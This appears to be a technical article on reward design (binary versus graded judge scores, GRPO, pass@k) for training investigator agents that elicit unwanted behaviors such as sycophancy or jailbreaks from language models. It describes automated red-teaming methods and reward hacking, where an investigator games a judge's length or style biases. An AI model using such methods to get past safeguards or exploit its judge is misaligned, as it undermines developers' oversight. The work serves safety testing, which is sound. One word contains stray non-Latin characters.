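# Graded and Binary Judge Scores as Rewards for Training Behavior-Elicitation Agents

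## How an investigator agent is trained and scored

Behavior elicitation is the search for prompts that lead a language model to show a particular behavior. Developers use it to learn, before users do, whether a model might flatter people, invent facts, or help with something it was trained to refuse. People can search for these prompts by hand, but the number of possible prompts is enormous, so a growing line of research uses a second language model to do the searching. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call this second model an investigator in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*.

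Reinforcement learning trains an investigator by trial and error, using a numerical reward. The investigator writes a prompt, the model under study responds, and a third model scores the response to produce the reward. A binary reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A graded reward has several levels, so a response can earn partial credit. The choice between them matters because the reward is the investigator's only information about the exchange.

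### One training step

Take a harmless behavior: the model under study agrees with a user's false claim. Li and colleagues drew targets of this kind from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. One of these is that matadors wave red capes because the color red angers bulls. (Bulls react to the movement of the cape.)

The investigator tries to elicit a behavior from the target model. The judge is a language model that scores the target's response against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. In the matador case, the rubric of Li and colleagues is a single question, whether the response supports the misconception. The investigator tries to elicit a response for which the answer is "yes".

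Vaguer behaviors need more work at this stage. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the work of the research lab Transluce, Schwettmann points out that people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy. The lab's tool Docent turns an intuitive description of a behavior into a detailed decision procedure, which human experts can then check. The lab builds the investigator's reward from such a rubric.

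With a rubric in hand, a training step is short. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, set it out in pseudocode, and it amounts to this:

1. The investigator reads the rubric and writes a group of prompts, all aimed at the same behavior. Burzyński and colleagues use groups of 64 when they train on a single behavior.
2. The target answers each prompt once.
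3. The judge reads each prompt together with its response and gives the pair a score.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the investigator's weights so that prompts like the high scorers become more likely.

Training updates only the investigator, while the target and the judge stay fixed. A penalty discourages the investigator from drifting too far from the model it started as.

### From score to update

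Step 4 uses a family of methods called policy gradients. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. After the investigator writes a prompt, the algorithm computes which small change to the investigator's weights would have made that prompt more probable. It then makes that change, makes the opposite change, or changes almost nothing, depending on how well the prompt scored.

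How well a prompt did depends on the score the investigator usually gets. A score of 6 out of 10 is good if it usually gets 2 and bad if it usually gets 9. The advantage measures this difference by subtracting the expected reward from the reward an action earned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage near zero should leave it roughly unchanged.

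Older methods train an additional neural network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which uses the average score of the group as the expectation. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

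Every token of the attempt receives the same advantage, so the algorithm needs many attempts to identify which phrase in a prompt elicited the behavior.

Suppose the investigator writes four prompts about matadors and the judge scores the responses from 1 to 10. The first two responses correct the misconception and score 1 each. The third calls the matter debated and scores 3. The fourth agrees with the misconception but adds a qualification, and scores 6. The mean is 2.75 and the standard deviation is about 2.05, so the advantages are −0.86, −0.86, +0.12 and +1.59. Training pushes hard toward the fourth prompt and away from the first two. It also pushes very slightly toward the third, although most people would call its response a failure.

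Because the formula divides by the spread, it makes no difference whether the judge scores out of 10 or out of 100. However, the division also gives extra weight to groups whose scores barely vary, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which describes a proposal to omit it. If all four responses had scored the same, every numerator would be zero and the investigator would learn nothing from the group, whatever the shared score was. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in such cases, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, but this does not create a training signal.

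GRPO is common, but Li and colleagues use direct preference optimization, which compares candidates in pairs and trains the model to favor whichever scored higher. Only the order of the scores matters in this method. A graded reward can often rank two failures, while a binary reward can only rank a success above a failure.

### Five ways to score one response

The response that earned a 6 might have read: "Yes, the red cape makes the bull angry, though the way it moves matters as well." Whether this counts as the target agreeing with the false claim depends on how the judge has to answer. The scores below are invented, but a real judge could plausibly give all of them to this sentence.

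| Format | What the judge returns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | "Yes" to the question whether the response supports the claim | 1 |
| Thresholded score, pass mark 7 | 6 out of 10 | 0 |
| Holistic intensity score | 6 out of 10 | 0.6 |
| Count of criteria met | "Yes" on three of four points: it agrees, states the claim as fact and voices no doubt, but it does mention the true cause | 0.75 |
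| Verdict probability | An 85 percent probability of answering "yes" | 0.85 |

The yes-or-no label comes from fields where success is easy to check. For mathematics problems, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the answer as equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. An elicitation judge has no answer key, so its label depends on a judgment about the threshold for a yes.

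A thresholded score is also 1 or 0, but the researcher sets the threshold after the judge has given its score. In results from Bloom, a tool for generating tests of model behavior, Anthropic counts a test run as showing a behavior, such as "delusional sycophancy", if it scores at least 7 out of 10. Anyone with the original scores can change the threshold without rerunning the judge. For example, the matador response would succeed with a threshold of 6.

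Holistic intensity scores vary mostly in their scale. The behavior judge in *Value Probes* (2026) rates the target from 0, for no sign of the behavior or a firm refusal, to 100, for a behavior that is clear and full. The software divides by 100 and records a 0 if it cannot read the judge's reply, so a formatting failure looks exactly like a failed elicitation. A judge in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, and GRPO compares eight responses to each prompt on that scale. With so few levels, ties are common. (The model in training there is the one that answers users, so it is not an investigator, but the reward works in the same way.)

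Some scales use named levels. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a judge choose among a strong match (1.0), a partial match (0.5), a weak or ambiguous match (0.2) and no match (0). The designer decides how much partial credit each level earns. With these values, five weak matches add up to one strong match, which may or may not be desirable. The rubrics also instruct the judge to score the stance a response takes and disregard its surface wording.

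A judge canევaluate a response against several criteria instead of making one overall judgment. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the judge answers six yes-or-no questions about each response, and the score is the number of points earned divided by six. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a GRPO judge that marks each criterion true or false, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. Both methods produce a graded score from binary answers. Two responses with the same total can meet completely different criteria, and a response can earn most of the points without meeting the criterion that defines the behavior.

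The verdict probability differs from the other rewards because it turns a yes-or-no question into a continuous score. Li and colleagues ask the judge the question and use the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "yes" as the reward, which requires access to the judge's internal probabilities. The score measures the judge's confidence rather than the strength of the behavior, so a mild but unmistakable agreement could score higher than an emphatic one in confusing language. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent increases the reward as much as a rise from 10 percent to 100 percent, so attempts that the judge would firmly reject can still differ greatly in reward.

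### The training reward and the reported result

The score used to train an investigator can differ from the one used to report its results. Burzyński and colleagues train theirs on a judge's score from 0 to 100, but count an attempt as a success only if it scores 100, which means the response meets every criterion in a strict rubric. An investigator's average score could therefore rise from 20 to 80 without any attempt succeeding. Pass-or-fail results also don't show whether the investigator was trained on a graded or a binary reward.

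The plainest way to report success is per attempt: the share of prompts that worked under a stated rule. Burzyński and colleagues estimate it from 256 prompts per behavior. Many papers instead report whether any of several attempts worked. This measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass@1 is simply the success rate per attempt. It comes from research on code generation, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimate. Generate *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* that succeed, and compute

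$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no success. The result is averaged over tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 50 successes in 200 attempts, which makes pass@1 equal to 0.25. Under the formula, pass@10 is 0.948. The guide prints 0.94, which matches the result of the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The difference is small here, and the choice of *k* matters far more. An investigator with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@32 of about 27.5 percent.

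Best-of-*k*, the corresponding idea for graded scores, is the highest score from *k* attempts. It can rank training methods differently than the average score does. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave a target the openings of web pages and kept the continuations it wrote. They then trained investigators to find prompts that would make the target produce those exact continuations, and scored them by the log probability that it would do so (closer to zero is better). Plain preference training averaged −0.922, with a best-of-*k* score of −0.621. Penalizing prompts that resembled earlier ones made the prompts more varied, which lowered the average to −1.150 because more attempts failed, but improved the best-of-*k* score to −0.528.

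Both measures assume that someone can recognize a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of a choice made by an oracle that already knows the tests. Their strongest code model solved 37.7 percent of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5 percent when the tests were used to select the answer, but only 44.5 percent when the model's own confidence was used. In elicitation, the oracle is usually a judge, which can make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 2 percent of failed responses as successes, and those errors were independent, a set of 25 failures would still produce a reported success about 40 percent of the time.

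In the misconception experiment of Li and colleagues, which includes the matador rubric, the full method succeeded on 85.2 percent of rubrics within 25 attempts. The same investigator's average log verdict probability was −2.612, equivalent to a typical probability of about 7 percent that the judge would output "yes". The first figure reflects the best of many attempts and the second an average over them, so either one alone would give quite a different impression of the investigator.

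### What a direct comparison would need

To find out which reward trains the better investigator, a researcher would train two copies of the same model with the same rubrics, targets, judge and number of attempts, changing only the format of the score. Ideally, the judge would give a 1-to-10 score in both arms, and the researcher would apply a pass mark in one of them, because asking the judge a yes-or-no question would change its instructions as well as the reward. Both investigators would then need the same final test, preferably scored by a judge that neither had trained against. Each arm would also need more than one run, because the random seed alone can change the result. In experiments by Burzyński and colleagues, pass@1 for one behavior ranged from 0 to 0.26 across three runs that differed only in their seed.

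No published experiment on investigator agents appears to meet these conditions. Indirect evidence can come from the mathematics of the advantage formula, controlled experiments on related tasks, and the training reports of teams that chose one format or the other. It can also come from measurements of how judges use their scales, audits of high-reward transcripts, and studies that score the same stored responses under more than one rule.

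## Theory: what each score format does to the learning signal

The advantage formula uses only the rewards from a group of attempts, so we can work out some differences between graded and binary rewards before training an investigator.

### Groups that teach nothing

With a binary reward, all the rewards in a group are equal, and the group teaches nothing, if all *G* attempts fail or all *G* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G and the chance that all succeed is p^G. The chance of a zero-variance group is the sum:

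$$P(\text{no signal}) = (1-p)^G + p^G$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this the silent-group rate. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression, assuming that the attempts are independent and share one success rate. That assumption is reasonable for an investigator that writes all its prompts for a rubric from the same instructions, but it would not hold for one that reads its earlier attempts before writing the next.

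| Success rate per attempt | G = 8 | G = 12 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 1% | 92% | 89% | 53% | 28% |
| 10% | 43% | 28% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An investigator often starts near the top of this table, because developers have usually trained the target to avoid the behavior. At a success rate of 1 percent, about 92 percent of groups of 8 produce no update. With groups of 64, the size that Burzyński and colleagues use for a single behavior, slightly more than half still produce none.

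Larger groups do not produce more successes for the same number of attempts. At a 1 percent success rate, 1,024 attempts contain about 10 successes, whether the researcher divides them into 128 groups of 8 or 8 groups of 128. About 10 of the 128 small groups contain a success, compared with about 6 of the 8 large ones. The large groups make it likely that the investigator learns something about most of the behaviors in a training step, but the step covers far fewer behaviors.

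Luo and colleagues also solve the formula for *p*, the success rate. For at least half of its groups to carry a signal, an investigator must succeed about 8.3 percent of the time with groups of 8, 1.1 percent with groups of 64, and 0.54 percent with groups of 128.

These calculations apply to one behavior at a time, so using them with an average success rate can be very misleading. Suppose the investigator never elicits half of its target behaviors and elicits each of the others in half of its attempts. Its average success rate is 25 percent, and at G = 8 the formula would give 10 percent of groups without a signal. The true share is about 50 percent, and larger groups would barely reduce it. Bay and Yearick applied the formula problem by problem to a large set of math problems and got 44 percent at G = 8, compared with 43 percent when they drew groups from the recorded attempts. The independence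 assumption therefore introduced little error there.

Groups with both successes and failures also differ in how much they teach. For a binary reward with *k* successes, Bay and Yearick prove that the update equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \times (\text{average direction of successes} - \text{average direction of failures})$$

where an attempt's direction is the change in the weights that would make it more probable. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four in eight. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs of one success and one failure that the algorithm can contrast, and by this measure the difference is larger: 7 pairs against 16. Averaged over all groups of 8, including those without a signal, there are 14 such pairs at a success rate of 50 percent and only 0.55 at 1 percent. A binary reward is therefore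 at its most informative when the investigator already succeeds about half the time.

### What partial credit adds

With a graded reward, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, a group is silent only if all its scores tie. If the judge gives score level ℓ with probability q_ℓ, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{no signal}) = \sum_\ell q_\ell^{\,G}$$

Suppose 1 percent of responses show the behavior fully and earn 1, 30 percent show some of it and earn 0.5, and 69 percent show none and earn 0. In groups of 8, all the scores tie about 5 percent of the time, which leaves no signal. A binary reward that counts only the full behavior would leave 92 percent of the groups without a signal.

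In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) describe partial credit as a gain in resolution, because a rubric can have as many reward levels as it has distinct weighted totals, while a binary verifier has two. Six yes-or-no criteria allow seven totals if they have equal weights, and 64 if the weights give every combination a different total.

The extra levels help only if the responses spread across them. If the target gives a flat refusal 99 percent of the time and the judge scores every refusal 0, the graded reward fails as often as the binary one. With the verdict probability as the reward, exact ties should be rare even among refusals, so nearly every group produces an update. Whether those updates are useful depends on why the scores differ.

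### Small differences become full-sized advantages

Suppose one of the eight attempts in group A succeeds and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. In group B, none of the eight attempts succeeds, but the judge gives one 0.2 and the other seven 0.1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, then seven 0s | 0.2, then seven 0.1s |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.1125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.0331 |
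| Best attempt's advantage | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Every other advantage | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Best attempt's advantage with 0.1 added to the standard deviation | 2.03 | 0.66 |

The spread of scores and the best attempt's lead over the mean are both a tenth as large in group B as in group A. Dividing the lead by the spread cancels this difference, so the investigator learns as strongly from a tenth of a point between two failures as from its only real success.

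*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that standardization gives every group with some variation the same total of squared advantages, however small the differences within the group are. (The paper's advantage for the best attempt is 2.47 because it computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator.) Binary rewards are much less exposed to this problem. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the largest possible standard deviation is only 1.51 times the smallest, so the division cannot magnify one group much more than another.

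The effect of the magnification on training depends on what causes the small differences. Suppose all eight responses in group B are equally unsuccessful and the judge gives one an extra tenth at random. The push toward that prompt is then arbitrary. Over many groups such pushes tend to cancel out, but they still add noise to every update, which can hide the effect of rare successes. A judge that tends to give the extra tenth to longer responses is a bigger problem, because those pushes add up and the investigator learns to elicit longer responses.

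Li, Jiang and colleagues may have seen this when they trained models to recommend films, with a reward equal to the share of Reddit users who had suggested each title. One run that standardized these rewards diverged after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally on the same kind of reward after they added a control on response length. They conclude that the magnification is a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

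Judging each criterion separately can reduce the noise before standardization. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the total is inversely proportional to the number of equally weighted criteria. With six criteria, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of about 2.4. Errors that the criteria share, such as a preference for confident prose, do not average out. Averaging also doesn't help much when the responses are equally good, because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise.

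Binary labels are also noisy, with errors that are less frequent than in graded scores but shift the reward by its full range. Suppose an investigator succeeds on 0.1 percent of its attempts, and the judge recognizes every success but also passes 1 percent of the failures. About ten of every eleven rewarded attempts would be failures. In a group of eight, each of these failures would typically receive an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real success.

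One remedy for the magnification is to leave out the division, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed for math problems. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) argues for doing the same with graded rewards. Under the standard formula, the groups (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) receive the same advantages, although the quality gap is ten times as large in the first group. In the paper's diagnostic run, training without the division improved the reward faster and reached a higher peak. This is limited evidence because improvement was measured by the training reward itself.

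For a binary reward, the division strengthens the updates from rare successes, which is useful in elicitation. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 tasks, each reduced to a single adjustable success probability, and trained on all of them for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the tasks reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A researcher who switches from binary to graded rewards may therefore need to change the normalization as well, and a comparison that keeps it fixed could favor one format for reasons unrelated to the judge.

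Adding a sizable constant to the standard deviation is a compromise. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, add 0.1 when they train an attacker model with 12 attempts per goal. In the example above, this gives the real success about three times the advantage of the trivial difference. This is better than treating the two equally, but the trivial difference still gets a large advantage for a tenth of a point.

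### When the judge inflates its scores

The simplest kind of scale inflation, in which the judge turns every score *r* into *ar* + *b* with *a* positive, has no effect on the learning signal from graded rewards but can completely change a thresholded score. The group mean becomes *a* times the old mean plus *b*, so *b* disappears when the formula subtracts the mean. The division then removes *a*, just as it removes the difference between a scale of 10 and a scale of 100. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proves that if the denominator contains a constant ε, the inflation changes it to ε/*a*. This is negligible for the tiny constants in most implementations, but not for a constant of 0.1.

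The table shows four responses that a careful judge would score 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. The pass mark is 7.

| Judge's habit | Scores | Graded advantages | Labels | Binary advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |
| Adds 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | the same | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 4.5, 6, 7.5, 9 | the same | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
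| Adds 4 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |
| Adds 6, up to a maximum of 10 | 9, 10, 10, 10 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |

Adding two points to every score is equivalent to lowering the pass mark from 7 to 5. In this group, the lower mark helps the investigator because the group now provides a learning signal, and the update favors the better responses. Once the investigator can reliably get responses that deserve a 5, however, the reward no longer gives it an incentive to do better.

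A researcher who has stored the graded scores and knows how inflated they are can raise the pass mark to compensate, which is impossible if the judge only returned "yes" or "no". A single correction works only if the judge inflates scores equally for every behavior. If it adds one point for flattery and three for invented facts, a common pass mark will be stricter for flattery. The graded advantages remain correct because GRPO only compares attempts at the same behavior.

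This protection ends when several scores reach the top of the scale and tie, as in the bottom row, because the investigator can no longer learn which of those responses was best. The response that deserved a 4 gets the same positive advantage as the one that deserved a 6. If the judge had also raised the weakest response's score to 10, the group would have provided no learning signal under either format.

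Compression can do harm even without ties. Suppose the real difference between two responses is four points and the judge's random error is typically about one point. If the judge compresses that difference to one point but its random error stays the same, the error is about as large as the difference. Standardization then restores the advantages to their previous size, but much more of each advantage is noise.

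The argument also assumes that the judge treats all responses in a group alike. If it adds two points only for a confident tone, the ranking can change. Graded scoring then rewards confidence wherever the scale has room for the bonus. Binary scoring with a pass mark of 7 rewards it only in responses that deserve at least 5 but less than 7, where the bonus turns a failure into a full success. Whether real judges inflate scores evenly or selectively needs to be measured.

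### Two investigators that the formats rank differently

So far the format has affected how much an investigator learns. It can also change what the investigator should learn to do. Take a rubric with six criteria of equal weight and two investigators:

| | Steady investigator | Erratic investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What it elicits | Four of six criteria, every time | All six criteria half the time, none otherwise |
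| Mean share of criteria met | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Rate of full success | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of at least one full success in five attempts | 0% | 97% |

A graded reward favors the steady investigator, while a binary reward favors the erratic one. Only the erratic investigator is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the target can be made to show the full behavior. The steady one might suit a developer who cares how far ordinary conversations drift toward the behavior.

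The same preference holds within a single training group. Suppose one investigator uses both styles, and a group of eight contains four steady prompts and four erratic ones, of which two succeed. Under the graded reward, each steady prompt gets an advantage of +0.23, each erratic success +1.15 and each erratic failure −1.61. The erratic prompts' advantages add up to −0.92, so the graded reward discourages the erratic style overall, even though its successes get the largest advantages. Under the binary reward, each success gets +1.73 and every other prompt −0.58, so this reward encourages the erratic style.

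Designers can choose a reward between these extremes. If the reward is the square of the share of criteria met, the steady investigator earns 0.44 and the erratic one still earns 0.5. This reverses the graded ranking but keeps some credit for partial success.

With equal weights, it also matters which four criteria the steady investigator meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that they will be the easiest ones. In a medical rubric, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water, which a model can produce with almost no effort. The paper argues only that the reward favors this outcome and does not claim to prove that training will reach it. In elicitation, the easy criteria might concern topic or format, while the hard one is the behavior itself.

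Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go a step further and analyze the path that training takes. In their simplified model, each possible output has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and the logit grows at a rate equal to

$$\text{probability of the output} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{the average reward})$$

The probability factor in this expression favors common outputs. Suppose a full success has probability 0.001 and earns 1, a partial success has probability 0.2 and earns 0.5, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.101. The logit of the full success grows at a rate of 0.001 × 0.899, or about 0.0009, while that of the partial success grows at 0.2 × 0.399, or about 0.08, which is almost 90 times faster. If the remaining probability is spread over many different failures, the full success becomes less likely at first,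 despite having the highest reward.

Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall near the mediocre output, and that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. Giving the mediocre output a low reward avoids the delay, and a strict binary reward effectively does this to a partial success.

This looks like a strong argument against partial credit, but it depends on two assumptions. The proof lets the algorithm compute the exact average update over all possible outputs, so even a success with a probability of one in a million contributes something. A real investigator learns only from the prompts it samples. The zero-variance formula captures that limitation but ignores the pull of mediocre outputs. When full successes are rare, the formula favors partial credit and the theorem favors withholding it, and each leaves out the effect that the other describes.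 (In smaller tests with sampled updates, Shang and colleagues saw similar stalling.)

The other assumption is that the outputs share no features, so making one more likely does not directly affect the others. Shang and colleagues show that if partial and full successes are similar, training that is drawn to the partial ones can still reach the full ones. The main question for elicitation is therefore whether prompts that partly work resemble prompts that fully work. A prompt that makes the target hesitate about matadors might need only one rewording to make it agree, or it might be a dead end if the only prompts that get full agreement take a completely different approach.

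Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two formatting constraints at once, using either partial credit for each constraint or an all-or-nothing reward. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could leave the model following only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In other cases of unequal difficulty, partial credit quickly taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the constraints were similarly difficult, both rewards tended to work.

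### Changes that a pass-or-fail label does not register

Researchers also use rewards to monitor training. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) asks which changes in a model's responses do not show up in the judge's verdicts. Cole treats each pass-or-fail verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a fixed cutoff. Two models are indistinguishable if each combination of verdicts across all the criteria occurs as often for one model as for the other.

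A binary verdict shows which side of the cutoff a score falls on, but not how far away it is. With one criterion and a cutoff of 7, responses with hidden scores of 4, 6, 8 and 9 receive the verdicts fail, fail, pass and pass. Halving each score's distance from the cutoff changes the scores to 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8, which improves the failures and weakens the successes but doesn't change any verdict. This holds for any stretch or squeeze around the cutoff, since it never moves a score across. With several criteria, each can be stretched or squeezed differently, and the pattern of agreement between their verdicts stays the same.

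If the researcher then adds a middle grade, "partly met", for scores above 5 and up to 7, the response that moved from 4 to 5.5 changes from "not met" to "partly met", and the squeeze becomes visible. Merging the two lower grades into a single fail hides it again.

Cole's Theorem 1 makes this precise for hidden scores that follow a joint normal distribution across the criteria. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and cutoff τ, the share of responses that pass depends only on (μ − τ)/σ, so many combinations of mean and spread give the same pass rate. With a cutoff of 7, for example, the pass rate is 16 percent both for scores with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 and for scores with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A second cutoff at 5 separates the two cases, because 84 percent of scores exceed it in the first and 50 percent in the second. Under the theorem's assumptions,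 two fixed cutoffs determine both the mean and the spread, so three grades are enough to remove the ambiguity and a fourth is not needed for this purpose.

The theorem requires the bell curve to hold both before and after the change, and the cutoffs to stay fixed. Both conditions are doubtful in elicitation. A target that usually refuses would produce mostly scores at the bottom of the scale and a few higher ones, which is not a bell curve. Cole also found signs that the cutoffs drifted during training on math and science problems. Without the bell curve, a third grade still reveals some changes, but not those that happen entirely within one grade.

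Even a continuous score cannot distinguish some real improvements from changes in style. Cole assumes that the criteria share a common factor, roughly overall quality, and differ in how sensitive they are to it. If two criteria have sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.4, a real improvement of half a unit raises their average scores by 0.4 and 0.2. If a confident or flattering style raises them by the same amounts, the resulting score distributions are identical. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as human review or a separate answer key. Cole constructed an example on math problems in which two models received identical distributions of grades on seven criteria, although the fitted model predicted accuracies 18 percentage points apart.

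The experimental support is narrower than the theory. Cole fitted distributions to a judge's scores on seven criteria for math answers and seven for science answers, then stretched one distribution at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the binary results. With three grades, a test on 1,024 responses detected each stretch at least 96.5 percent of the time, but the test relied on exact knowledge of both distributions, which a researcher watching a training run would not have. Searches through real training outputs found no harmful change that the binary results completely hid, and the underlying model did not fit a set of medical conversations.

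Cole recommends using the three grades as the reward, with 0.5 for a criterion that the response partly meets. The analysis offers more direct support for recording the middle grade than for using it as a reward. A researcher could record all three grades, train only on pass or fail, and still see whether an investigator's failures were getting closer to passing. This would be valuable early in training, when a binary success rate can stay at zero for many steps whether or not the investigator is improving.

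### What the formulas cannot settle

These results all treat the success rate as fixed, but training is supposed to change it. An investigator that begins at 1 percent might learn enough from its first few successes that zero-variance groups soon become uncommon, or it might lose what it learned before it finds more. The zero-variance formula doesn't give the number of successes needed. Bay and Yearick's account of the update also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model and the limits that training algorithms place on step size.

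The formulas also treat each behavior separately. An investigator that trains on many rubrics might learn from the easy ones how to write prompts that work on the hard ones. Silent groups would then do less harm than the table suggests, because the investigator would not need first successes on the hard behaviors to start learning them. This would help a binary reward most.

Some of the missing numbers are easy to measure before training. A researcher can collect a few hundred attempts per behavior, score them on a graded scale, and compute how often groups would tie under each format. Having the judge score the same responses several times would show how its random error compares with the differences between responses. Neither check can show whether prompts that earn partial credit lead to prompts that fully succeed, because that depends on how the investigator's attempts change as it learns.

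## Controlled experiments comparing sparse and graded rewards

Nearly all published experiments that change only the reward format train models to answer questions or search for documents, so they are indirect evidence about investigator agents. The one exception trains an attacker, but only against a single target. Many papers call a binary reward "sparse" and a graded reward "dense".

### When success is rare at the start

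Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared binary and graded rewards on tasks where they could measure the starting success rate exactly. In one task, a model had to produce a particular movie quotation. The binary reward required the complete quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The graded reward depended on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation.

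The other task was a single mathematics competition problem. The binary reward checked the final answer, while the graded reward also gave partial credit when a judge model found any of five milestones in the solution.

| Task and model | Success before training | After binary reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
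| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Math problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Math problem, same model after practice on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Partial credit made a large difference in three of the six cases, all with starting success rates below 4 percent. It made almost no difference when the model already succeeded about a quarter of the time. It also failed completely for Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, so a graded reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behavior.

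The starting success rate alone does not predict when a binary reward will work. Two models started at almost the same rate, 3.5 percent on the quotation and 3.9 percent on the math problem, but the model trained on the quotation learned its task almost perfectly while the other stalled. One possible reason is that every correct quotation is the same text, so each success reinforces the same words, while correct solutions to a math problem can differ. Even the successful run made little progress for about 40 steps, so a researcher who stopped it early would have concluded that the binary reward had failed.

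The 92.2 percent also reflects careful reward design. Clay and colleagues gave the five milestones increasing weights, from 0.05 to 0.25, because equal credit might have taught the model to complete three steps and stop. They deducted 0.3 for repeating steps that had already earned credit and 0.5 for leaving out the final-answer box. They could set these rewards and penalties because they knew the solution, and they tested the model on the problem it had trained on.

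### Nearly perfect answers that earn nothing

Long rubrics can make full success rare even when a model is fairly good at its task. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about heart health. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, some for good content and others for unsafe or unwanted content. Training ran for 1,000 steps with groups of six answers, for a total of 6,000 answers.

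They then scored these answers under eight reward formulas. The binary formula required an answer to meet every positive criterion with no violations, and only 21 of the 6,000 answers (0.35 percent) earned any reward. Answers with 92, 89 and 88 percent of the available points received zero. Since 21 successes can appear in at most 21 of the 1,000 groups, at least 97.9 percent of the groups would have provided no training signal.

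The two rewards that the study proposes keep partial credit. Let *s* be the share of positive points that an answer earns, *v* the share of negative points it incurs, and *n* the number of criteria. The hybrid reward is

$$\max(0,\ 15s - 4.5v) + 5 \text{ if the answer is perfect}$$

and the complexity-aware reward is

$$20 \times \max(0,\ s - 0.5v)^{1.2} \times \left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

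Both were above zero for 62.2 percent of the answers. A simple linear score was above zero for the same share, so the increase comes from the partial credit rather than the additional terms.

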